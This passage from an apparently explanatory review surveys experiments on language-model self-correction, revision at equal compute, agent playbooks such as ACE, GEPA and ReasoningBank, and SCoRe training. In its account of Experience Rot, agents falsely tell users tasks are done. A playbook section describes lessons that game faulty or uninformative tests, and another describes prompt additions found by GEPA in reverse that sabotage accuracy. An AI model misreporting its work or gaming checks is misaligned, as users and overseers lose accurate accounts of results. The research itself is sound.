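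To find out why some tasks benefit more, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each of BBEH's 23 subtasks on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain rose with verifiability (a rank correlation of 0.65) and with reasoning (0.54). Film recommendation scored low on both and lost 4.3 points, while zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, gained 16.2. But the ratings explain only part of the variation. The subtask rated easiest to verify, completing sequences of brackets, gained 3.1 points, and for Gemini 3 Pro alone the correlation with verifiability was 0.13.

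The HLE gains may come from new guesses rather than corrections. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the questions correctly, but in revision it changed 77% of those answers to wrong ones, keeping only 2.5 of the 11 points. Its score still rose by 2.5 points because it changed a larger number of wrong answers to right ones. A model that abandons most of its correct answers is probably guessing again, and with 200 questions the rise amounts to five questions. Haiku behaved similarly in Codenames, where it replaced 98.7% of its clues and scored lower.

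Differences between the prompts are another reason for doubt. On the open-answer part of BBEH, the first prompt told the model that it was a "precise short-answer engine" and asked for just the exact answer. The later prompts asked it to examine the logic and then to give its reasoning followed by an answer. On SAT, only the second prompt told the model to check the clauses of the formula one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but these prompts gave better instructions on how to work, so the revisions were not compared with the best possible first answer. Some of the gain may come simply from asking the model to write out its working. If so, models that already reason at length before answering, such as the Gemini Pro models, should gain the least.

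Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with drawing several answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results are good evidence that revision can improve an answer without outside information, particularly on SAT, but they don't show whether it is better than other ways to use the same computation.

### Second attempts at an open-ended task

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a task with explicit rules but no single right answer. The models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems at first to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new question had to be clear and fairly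 simple, have a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and not copy a published test item.

In each session, a model produced four questions. Three language models judged them, and a question failed if any judge objected on a required criterion. The program then told the model which questions had failed. The model explained the failures and wrote itself advice in three forms (an explanation, keywords and step-by-step instructions), and the researchers tested each form in a separate second attempt. In a fourth version of the second attempt, the model received only a request for replacements, with no advice.

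The pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441 on average. The loop kept every question that had already passed, so the score could not fall. A plain second try would also have raised it. If each replacement had the same 23% chance of passing as the original, the final rate would be

0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230 = 0.407

which is most of the way to the observed figure. The comparison differs between the two versions of the task. When models had to invent questions, the same sum predicts 0.314 and the actual rate was 0.281. When they could look for existing trick questions outside the test, it predicts 0.494 and the actual rate was 0.602. So the second attempt may have done better than a blind retry in the search version, perhaps because the model knew which candidates to discard.

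The comparison between forms of advice supports the same conclusion. Plain replacement did about as well as keywords or instructions. Explanations recovered roughly one more question than the other three when the researchers pooled all the models, but had no significant advantage within six of the eight models. The written reflection therefore added little reliable benefit beyond a second try at questions already marked as failures.

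Weatherhead and colleagues also recorded why questions failed. In 97 of 120 categorised cases (80.8%), the second attempt failed for the same kind of reason as the first. Many of these repeats would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Across all failed second attempts, the repeat rate was 85%, compared with the 75% expected if failures were drawn at random from the same mix. This excess of 10 or 11 points is better evidence than the raw rate that models weren't acting on their own diagnoses. The judges agreed only moderately with human markers.

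A critique can include a rule but fail to apply it, as in one failure by OpenAI's o4-mini. While considering a well-known riddle about lily pads doubling in a pond, the model reasoned that it must not copy from the Cognitive Reflection Test, wrongly stated that the riddle was not part of the test, and submitted the riddle. On the second attempt, it submitted the riddle again with the same justification.

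Newer models can also give good explanations despite poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 acknowledged its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it had matched only 23% of the texts correctly when shown them without context, below the 33% expected from guessing. Lee did not ask for revised answers, and each session started afresh, so the explanations could not improve any answers. Because it used only three texts, the study is mainly a warning against treating an articulate explanation as a sign that the model will do better next time.

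### Finding, locating and fixing an error

A successful correction appears to need three abilities: recognising that an answer is wrong, finding the faulty step and producing a better answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured these separately in three older models, testing each model only on the school mathematics problems it had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed in one revision | Fixed when given the model's own guess at the faulty step |
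|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 errors when asked for a verdict, but fixed 43 when asked to check and correct its solution. It probably fixed many by working through the problem again, without first identifying a mistake. Two of the models corrected fewer errors when pointed to the step they had blamed, perhaps because the guess was wrong and drew attention away from the real error. According to the study's abstract, such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

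The study provides only weak evidence that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own errors. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, fixed 5 of its 30 errors, and at GPT-3.5's rate it would have fixed 8. A difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. The models also classified their own errors by type, which is a questionable method because their ability to find errors is itself in doubt.

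Stav and colleagues' results on newer models are also inconclusive. On the open-answer part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model and fixed only about 9% of its errors, compared with 14% to 24% for the other four. On the multiple-choice part, it fixed 25%, the second-highest rate. It's plausible that strong models make errors they can't easily fix, but this seems to depend on the task.

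Recognising errors is not enough when the model can't produce a better answer. The eight open-weight models that Samanta and colleagues tested flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. After flagging an answer, a model regenerated it from the step it considered faulty. Even so, only 10.8% of the wrong answers ended up right, as noted earlier. For these models, repair was at least as large a problem as feedback, which Kamoi and colleagues had identified as the bottleneck.

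In other cases, a model rarely tries to repair its first answer because it accepts that answer on review. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, review their answers up to ten times and stop when they found no error. GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its answers at the first review on each of three tests.

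| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 1,273 questions from US licensing exams | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA, 244 questions from Spanish specialist exams | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA, 500 questions about research abstracts | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes range from a gain of about 15 correct answers to a loss of 10, and more rounds didn't reliably help. Zhan and colleagues conclude that reflection is more useful for studying how a model behaves than for making medical answers dependable. The small net changes fit the pattern in Stav and colleagues' work, because a model without an external source to check against has no simple way to verify a diagnosis.

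### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may have the knowledge to correct an error and still fail to correct it in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated lack of knowledge from failure to use it by inserting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model might correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but end its reply without comment when the same error is inserted there.

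Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer is lower after its own error than after a user's. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. A model with that blind spot that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it 28.4% of the time after its own. The tests covered trivial questions, school mathematics and harder mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models, which generate long working before the answer, had little or no blind spot.

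Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, nearly matching DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which are polished answers that almost never show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. The examples used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections, and training a small Llama model on a few thousand of these examples also shrank its blind spot.

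Tsui found further evidence inside two small models, where the average difference in internal activity between the two conditions was consistent across tasks. Shifting a model's activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the model correct more of its own errors, while shifting it by the same amount in a random direction generally did not. The word "Wait" hardly changed activity along this pattern, so it seems to prompt corrections through a different mechanism.

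These experiments show that the models had unused ability to correct errors, but the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often that ability would help in practice. Tsui inserted the errors into the text. When the test used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the same text was presented as someone else's. Every test item also contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The two conditions also differ in the error's position as well as its source. A user's error comes before the model starts a new reply, while the model's own error comes in the middle or at the end of a reply, where the most likely continuation may be to stop.

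The blind spot is also far from total. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that every model tested sometimes recovered. On competition mathematics, the ordinary models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model. The inserted errors meaningfully reduced accuracy for every model except DeepSeek-R1.

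### Revision against fresh attempts at equal cost

A model that drafts an answer and then goes through three rounds of criticism and revision makes seven calls. The same seven calls could produce seven independent answers, from which a program takes the most common, a method called self-consistency. It needs no answer key or critique, and it is hard to beat. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and each fresh answer has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of seven is then right 71% of the time. If the model instead revised one answer three times and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones in each round, it would have to fix about 20% of its wrong answers in each round to match that accuracy.

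In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with a vote among the same number of independent answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% after six responses in total, while a vote among six answers scored 85.3%. After another round of criticism, which brought the total to nine responses, debate scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine answers scored 88.2%.

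*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) is the most direct test of reflection itself. It measures the accuracy of voting over repeated samples at a range of token counts, then tests whether a reflection method is more accurate than voting for the same number of tokens. Self-Refine and Reflexion were both less accurate on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Models this small are weak at judging answers, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

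Outside feedback, such as an error message, changes the comparison by giving a revision information that a fresh attempt doesn't have. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on HumanEval. Each model either repaired its program up to five times, seeing the error messages, or wrote five independent programs. Repair did at least as well as fresh attempts for all but the smallest model, which had 8 billion weights, and it used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. Some of the saving may come from stopping as soon as a program passes, which a procedure that tested each fresh program in turn could also do. Even so, this is a better result for repair than the near-tie that Olausson and colleagues found with GPT-4 in 2023.

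Models can also combine revision with sampling. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (October 2026) presents a method for dividing computation between the two. It cites earlier work that decided the split using a trained verifier and a prediction of each question's difficulty. The paper still says that revision without outside feedback often fails to improve reasoning and planning.

### Which designs isolate reflection

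A rise in score after revision can have several causes, and most designs leave more than one of them in play.

| Design | Examples | What could produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Revise only answers known to be wrong | Huang and colleagues with the answer key; Weatherhead and colleagues | the critique, the outside verdict, or just another try |
| Insert an error and see whether the model corrects it | Tsui | ability to correct errors, with no right answers at risk |
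| Revise every answer and compare with the first | Huang and colleagues without the key; Stav and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues | the critique, extra computation, or better instructions in the second prompt |
| Repair with error messages against fresh attempts | *How Many Tries Does It Take?* | the information in the error messages, and the model's use of it |
| Combine several answers with and without critiques | Li and colleagues | the critiques and the computation spent on them |
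| Revise against a vote at equal cost | *Sample More, Reflect Less* | revision being a better use of computation than more attempts |

The first two designs can't show whether a model would improve if it had to decide for itself which answers to change. The third can, and it supports the limited claim that, without outside information, recent models often improve answers they can check against explicit conditions. To attribute the improvement to the critique, an experiment also has to give the first answer equally good instructions and use the same amount of computation with and without the critique. Li and colleagues come closest to meeting the first requirement, because both of their conditions start from answers to the same prompt. *Sample More, Reflect Less* matches the computation.

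Both controls would be most informative on SAT, since it produced the largest gains. Voting would be a poor baseline for SAT, because one formula can have many valid solutions and independent answers may never agree. A better baseline would be to sample several solutions, have the model check each one clause by clause, and submit the first that passes. If this matched revision with the same number of tokens, the gain would come from checking, and the model would not need to reflect on what went wrong.

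## Experiments on agents that carry written lessons from task to task

Experiments with playbooks test whether a lesson is useful beyond the task that produced it. The reported gains are often large, but most come from tasks that closely resemble the earlier ones. The same procedure can also produce a playbook that makes the agent perform worse than it would with no playbook.

### How ACE builds a playbook

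Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, introduced a method called ACE that divides the work among three roles. One model plays all of them, with a different prompt for each:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, then writes an explanation of what worked and what went wrong. It can refine this explanation up to five times.
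3. The Curator condenses the explanation into a few new entries, which ordinary program code adds to the playbook.

Each entry is a short item, such as a strategy or a common mistake, with an identification number and two counters that record how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. The design includes a step that merges entries with nearly the same meaning.

The playbook can grow offline or online. Offline, the agent works through a set of training tasks up to five times, then the researchers freeze the playbook and test it on other tasks. Online, the agent works through the test tasks one at a time and updates the playbook after each, so a lesson can affect only later tasks.

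The main benchmark was AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, such as email, music and payments, that the agent operates by writing code. The other two benchmarks were financial. FiNER involves labeling items in company reports with the right one of 139 labels, and Formula involves financial calculations. The table shows offline scores in percent. Each AppWorld score is the average of the share of tasks the agent completed and the share of groups of related tasks it completed in full.

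| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Playbook built with correct answers | Playbook built without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.1, AppWorld (normal test set only) | 54.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.1, Formula | 73.0 | 84.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.1, FiNER | 73.5 | 81.0 | 78.2 |

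On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code runs or produces an error, so it can learn something from an attempt without an answer key. FiNER gives no such feedback, and a wrong label looks much like a right one. DeepSeek gained almost nothing there without the correct answers, and when it updated its playbook online without them, it scored 67.3%, 3.4 points worse than with no playbook. But DeepSeek gained 15.5 points on Formula, another finance task, without an answer key, so one isn't always necessary even in finance.

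The lessons seem fairly specific to the tasks. On AppWorld's harder test set, DeepSeek completed 41.5% of tasks without a playbook and 54.4% with one it had built offline without answers. When it kept adding lessons during the test, it completed 66.0%.

The playbook more than doubled the input for each AppWorld task, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. Much of this text is the same every time, so a provider can reuse earlier processing and charge less. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse cut input costs by 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with other ways of improving a prompt, but not with giving the plain agent more attempts for the same money.

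### Three other ways to store experience

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses reflection to rewrite a prompt instead of adding to a list. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) and *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) store experience without an answer key.

| Method | What it stores | Feedback it needs | Example of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | a rewritten prompt for each part of a system | scored training examples, with text such as error messages | GPT-4.1 Mini, average of six benchmarks: 53.0 → 65.2 |
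| Dynamic Cheatsheet | strategies and pieces of code | the model's own judgement of its answers | GPT-4o, Game of 24: 10 → 99 |
| ReasoningBank | titled strategies from successes and failures | the model's own verdict on each attempt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena: 40.5 → 48.8 |

GEPA starts with a basic prompt and runs it on a few training examples. A model reads the records of these runs, the scores and any written feedback, then proposes a new prompt. The program keeps the new prompt only if it scores higher on the same examples, and then tests it on a larger validation set. The program chooses the next prompt to develop from those that score best on at least one validation example, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a single early success. When the search ends, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

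These prompts can contain real insight into a task. One for HotpotQA, where a question often needs two searches, includes advice to use the second search to find the missing but related subject. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether advice like this transfers between models. They optimised prompts with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2 points it gained from prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. HotpotQA accounted for half of the transferred gain, while scores on the two mathematics benchmarks rose by only 3.3 and 1.1 points. This is evidence that prompts can transfer between models, but the experiment didn't test transfer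 between kinds of task, because each prompt was used on the task it was optimised for.

Dynamic Cheatsheet's most striking result came from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4o improved because, early in the series of 100 puzzles, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, saved it, and reused it for the rest. With the same instructions but an empty memory, it solved only 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score went from 12% to 14%. Suzgun and colleagues also found that small models benefited little, because they produced too few correct solutions to fill the memory with useful material.

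ReasoningBank gives each lesson a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Before a task, the program finds the most similar past tasks and puts their lessons in the prompt. Afterwards, a model decides whether the attempt succeeded and writes new lessons. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.2 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4.6. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

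On the shopping tasks, making five attempts at each task and selecting the best raised the score of an agent without memory to only 42.2%, while an agent with ReasoningBank reached 49.7% in a single attempt. The comparison is rough, and the result may depend on how well the system picked the best attempt, but it's good evidence that stored lessons can improve scores more than extra attempts.

### How playbooks lose content or go wrong

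ACE adds entries to its playbook one by one because rewriting the whole playbook can erase most of its contents. Zhang and colleagues observed this problem with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% without memory. When they ran ACE with whole rewrites, it averaged 56.9% on the normal test set, compared with 70.3% with separate entries and 53.3% without a playbook. Most of ACE's gain on that test therefore depended on adding entries separately.

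ACE's design includes a merging step, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the published code only adds entries and doesn't prune them effectively. The playbook can then grow too long for the context window, so the study capped it at 100 entries in its experiments.

Extra text can also lower a model's accuracy well before it fills the context window. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to a prompt that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" from the instructions instead of an answer.

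*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often ordinary playbooks do harm. For each of 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, the researchers grew three ACE playbooks from the same tasks in different orders. The first playbook helped in five combinations, made little difference in two and lowered success by more than five points in four. The largest loss in any run was 69.6 points.

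Scores sometimes differed widely between runs. In one AppWorld setting, Qwen3.8 27B scored 78.4% without a playbook and 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with its three playbooks. An experiment that grew only one playbook could therefore have shown a small gain or a large loss. On AlfWorld, a playbook raised the same model's score from 74.9% to 97.5%.

Zhang and colleagues had found ACE more robust when they made the Reflector write harmful lessons for FiNER. With harmful lessons at every fifth step, DeepSeek scored 76.1%, above its 70.7% without a playbook. It fell below that level, to 66.7%, only when the lessons were harmful at every step. The two results are compatible, because the harmless lessons in the FiNER test came from reflection with correct answers, and Pham and colleagues used smaller models. A bad rule about how to finish an AppWorld task can also affect every task, while a bad entry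 about one financial label does limited damage.

### When an agent meets each task only once

Offline training lets an agent repeat the same tasks. In real work, an agent may be unable to retry a task because it has already sent a payment or deleted a file. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studied agents that meet each task once and have to build up useful experience as they go.

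Hu first asked whether the process that writes the playbook could improve with experience. In ACE, the playbook accumulates lessons about the tasks, but the Reflector and Curator keep no record of which kinds of lesson worked well. Hu gave the playbook-writing process its own memory in two versions, one of which built up that memory beforehand by retrying tasks offline. This is a modest step towards metacognition, because the system could in principle learn how to learn.

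Neither version reliably beat its ACE-style baseline on AppWorld. This may be because AppWorld's tasks are related and reuse the same apps, so an ordinary playbook already captures much of what there is to learn. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much larger playbook and performed worse. Hu suggests that letting the prompt grow unchecked may have hurt performance.

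Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks span 32 software applications. Agents using ACE did not consistently outperform agents without a playbook. The tasks might have had too little in common, the Reflector might have drawn the wrong lessons, or the tests might have been faulty, but the scores alone couldn't show which.

Hu therefore built an automated procedure for investigating failures and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. The procedure used records of the agents' attempts and the benchmark's internal files, and it had to support its findings with evidence. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks. In 35 of them, it also found an agent error supported by evidence. The other 39 had no established agent error to learn from.

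These numbers don't show how common faults are across Toolathlon, because Hu chose tasks that agents often fail, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, 40 of them with faulty tests, and agents frequently fail 36 of the faulty tasks and 24 of the 160 sound ones. An audit of the 60 frequently failed tasks would find faults in 60% of them, three times the true rate of 20%. The 74 tasks do set a minimum for the number of Toolathlon tasks with problems, though a problem found in a task may not have caused the failure.

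### Working out what a failure should teach

A faulty test can do lasting damage if an agent learns from it. Suppose a user asks an agent for a month's sales after refunds. The agent subtracts the refunds correctly, but whoever wrote the test forgot to, so the test rejects the answer. The subtraction was the only unusual step in the failed attempt, so the Reflector adds a lesson to the playbook: "Report total sales without subtracting refunds."

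Now suppose that 20 of the next 100 tasks involve refunds and that the agent would normally get 16 of these right. If it follows the lesson in 18 of the 20 and gets all of those wrong, it will get an average of 1.6 right from the other two, so one faulty test leads to about 14 fewer correct answers in 100 tasks.

The problem is harder to detect if some of the later tests have the same fault. The agent passes those tests by following the lesson, so the Reflector marks the lesson as helpful. If every refund test has the fault, the agent's score rises as its work gets worse. After the first failure, the Reflector should have detected that the test contradicted the request and written no lesson. It would probably need to see the test to do this. Hu's procedure had access to the benchmark's internal files, but a deployed agent often receives only a report that it failed.

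Pham and colleagues found a real lesson that went wrong in a similar way, but because of uninformative feedback rather than a faulty test. AppWorld agents finish each task with a command that can include an answer. Many tasks don't require one, and the baseline prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce includes an instruction to omit it in those cases. After training with only pass or fail results, Qwen3.8 27B wrote a rule to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string" as the answer. With rules like this in its prompt, it gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that needed none, compared with 37.5% without them. When the Reflector could see which tests had failed, it didn't write such a rule.

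The Reflector marked this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It received only attempts made with the rule, so it couldn't compare them with attempts made without it. In three of the four settings where the first playbook did harm, a version cut down to the entries the model most often marked helpful still did harm.

Pham and colleagues made the missing comparison with a randomised experiment. They grouped related lessons into eight blocks, and a program included or omitted each block at random on practice tasks. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with a block and 70% without it, the block's estimated effect is −10 points and the program drops it. The program then tests the trimmed playbooks, the full playbooks and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and uses whichever scores best.

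| How the lessons were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1% |
| Whole playbook | 55.5% |
| Lessons chosen by the agent's own judgement | 53.8% |
| Lessons chosen by randomised experiment | 66.9% |

These averages cover ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, three open models and three benchmarks. The playbooks contained enough good advice for a gain of almost 13 points over no playbook, but the agent couldn't tell which advice was good. Measuring the effect of the advice on practice tests could identify it, provided the tests were sound. If the tests had the refund fault, the experiment would also keep the bad lesson.

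ReasoningBank's results seem to suggest that accurate feedback matters less, at least when the errors are random. The model's verdicts on its own shopping attempts were right only 72.7% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that simulated verdicts anywhere from 70% to 90% accurate led to similar success rates. They simulated the errors by reversing verdicts at random, which produces scattered bad lessons. A faulty test or a missing detail can instead produce the same bad lesson repeatedly.

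Reflection can also make an agent do more work without improving the results much. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (July 2026) had openPangu-Embedded-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 research papers. They tested a fixed sequence of steps and two agents that had memory and could retry. One agent reflected by fixed rules, such as treating an empty result as a problem, and the other also used the language model to reflect.

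| System | Dataset records | Papers covered | Records with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 158 | 42 | 19.0% |
| Agent with rule-based reflection | 165 | 43 | 16.4% |
| Agent with added model reflection | 168 | 43 | 18.5% |

The two agents shared a log of 50,189 lines, about seven times as many as the fixed sequence's 7,084, and it mentioned retries 2,222 times. The increase per agent was therefore smaller, perhaps three or four times. Still, the process changed far more than the output. The agent that added model reflection to the rules found three more records than the agent with rules alone and ten more than the fixed sequence. It found 30 records that the fixed sequence had missed, but missed 20 that the fixed sequence had found. Each system ran only once, and there was no complete list of correct answers, so some of the extra records may be wrong.

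Two of the logged cases show why the extra activity achieved so little. In one, the model correctly noted in its reflection that the agent was relying too much on the abstract and introduction and should look in the sections on experiments, but the agent had no tool for retrieving a particular section. In the other, the agent found no datasets in a paper on the mathematics of decision processes. This counted as a failure under the rules, so the agent searched again until it ran out of retries. A paper like that may well use no datasets, in which case the first result was right.

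### Whether lessons carry over to other tasks

Playbooks clearly help with new examples of a familiar kind of task. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested agents that act through a physical or simulated body. On each of four tasks that require precise movements, the agent worked through ten scenes in a row and revised its notes as it went. Successes rose from 6 of 40 attempts (15.0%) to 19 (47.5%). Adding a visual replay of earlier attempts brought no further gain. The notes kept most of their benefit when the agent wasn't told whether it had succeeded. The task stayed the same within each series, so the lessons only had to carry over to new scenes.

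The evidence for broader transfer is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues report that ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.6 points higher than the strongest alternative on WebArena tasks that involve more than one website, but there are only 29 such tasks. Compared with no memory, ReasoningBank solved one more task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, two more with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

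On Mind2Web, a benchmark that tests agents on unfamiliar websites and subject areas, the gains were mainly in individual steps. In new subject areas, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of steps right with ReasoningBank, up from 31.9%, but it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%. The lessons carried over to some extent, but not enough for the agent to be useful on its own.

An AppWorld prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce contains both general lessons and answers to a single task. One lesson is to split a bill by dividing the total by the number of roommates plus one, which works for any shared bill. Another rule is to put files from March in a folder called Rome and files from April in one called Santorini, which could mislead an agent sorting another user's files.

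Turning experience into general advice can also discard useful detail. *Memory Tax* (2026) used Qwen3.5 4B to compare ReasoningBank and three other memory methods with a simpler one that pastes the full records of the most similar past tasks into the prompt. Written strategies could do better than the full records on web tasks, but several of the memory methods did worse than the full records on tasks that involved operating tools.

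One response is to limit where each lesson applies. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different branches and families of tasks, because a rule that helps with one family may harm another. A lesson moves to the general playbook only after evidence from several branches supports it. As with Reflexion, the designers set this procedure in advance.

### Whether lessons last

GEPA's results show that written advice can remain useful when a different model reads it. The benchmark sequences here run to hundreds of tasks at most, in environments that usually stay the same, so they don't show whether the lessons in a playbook would stay true over months of real use.

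In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when their tools change, which is a likely problem. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in one called "guests". After a change, the services still accepted requests in the old form without an error, but ignored the part they didn't recognise. Six models from 2026 completed a task, then received a similar one on either the same version or the other.

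In some tasks, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, so an agent might know that priorities run from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents without experience succeeded on 63% of these tasks. Agents with experience of the current version succeeded on all of them, because the earlier request had explained the values, while agents with experience of the other version succeeded on only 23%.

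Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded on only 26% to 49% of tasks, while agents without experience succeeded on 88% to 100%. The experienced agents copied their earlier command even when the prompt included the tool's current definition, which listed the new field. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before acting. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

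The problem appeared whether the experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or saved scripts, and it got worse as the number of earlier tasks increased. The setting was artificial because the researchers built the services to hide every change. But some real services ignore unknown fields, and an agent that relies on success messages would then keep trusting the old lesson. Announcing that the tool had changed barely helped. Checking the stored result after each action worked but took more than twice as many model calls.

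## Experiments on training reflection into a model's weights

A lesson trained into the weights stays in the model across conversations, with no playbook to reload. But training is more demanding than writing a note because it requires access to the weights, specialised chips and many scored attempts. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A user can delete a bad line from a playbook, but training adjusts numbers that also affect unrelated tasks, so learning something new can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

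Most of the experiments in this section use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make a set of example outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs that the model produces itself.

### SCoRe: rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own mathematics. After the model answered a problem, whether rightly or wrongly, they told it that the solution might contain an error and asked it to rewrite the solution if so. Before training, accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

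"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tests supervised fine-tuning on corrections. One version uses STaR, which trains a model on its own successful outputs, and keeps only the exchanges in which Gemini turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, pairs wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The paper also tests adding examples in which both answers were right.

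| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right, share of all problems | Right to wrong, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
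| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

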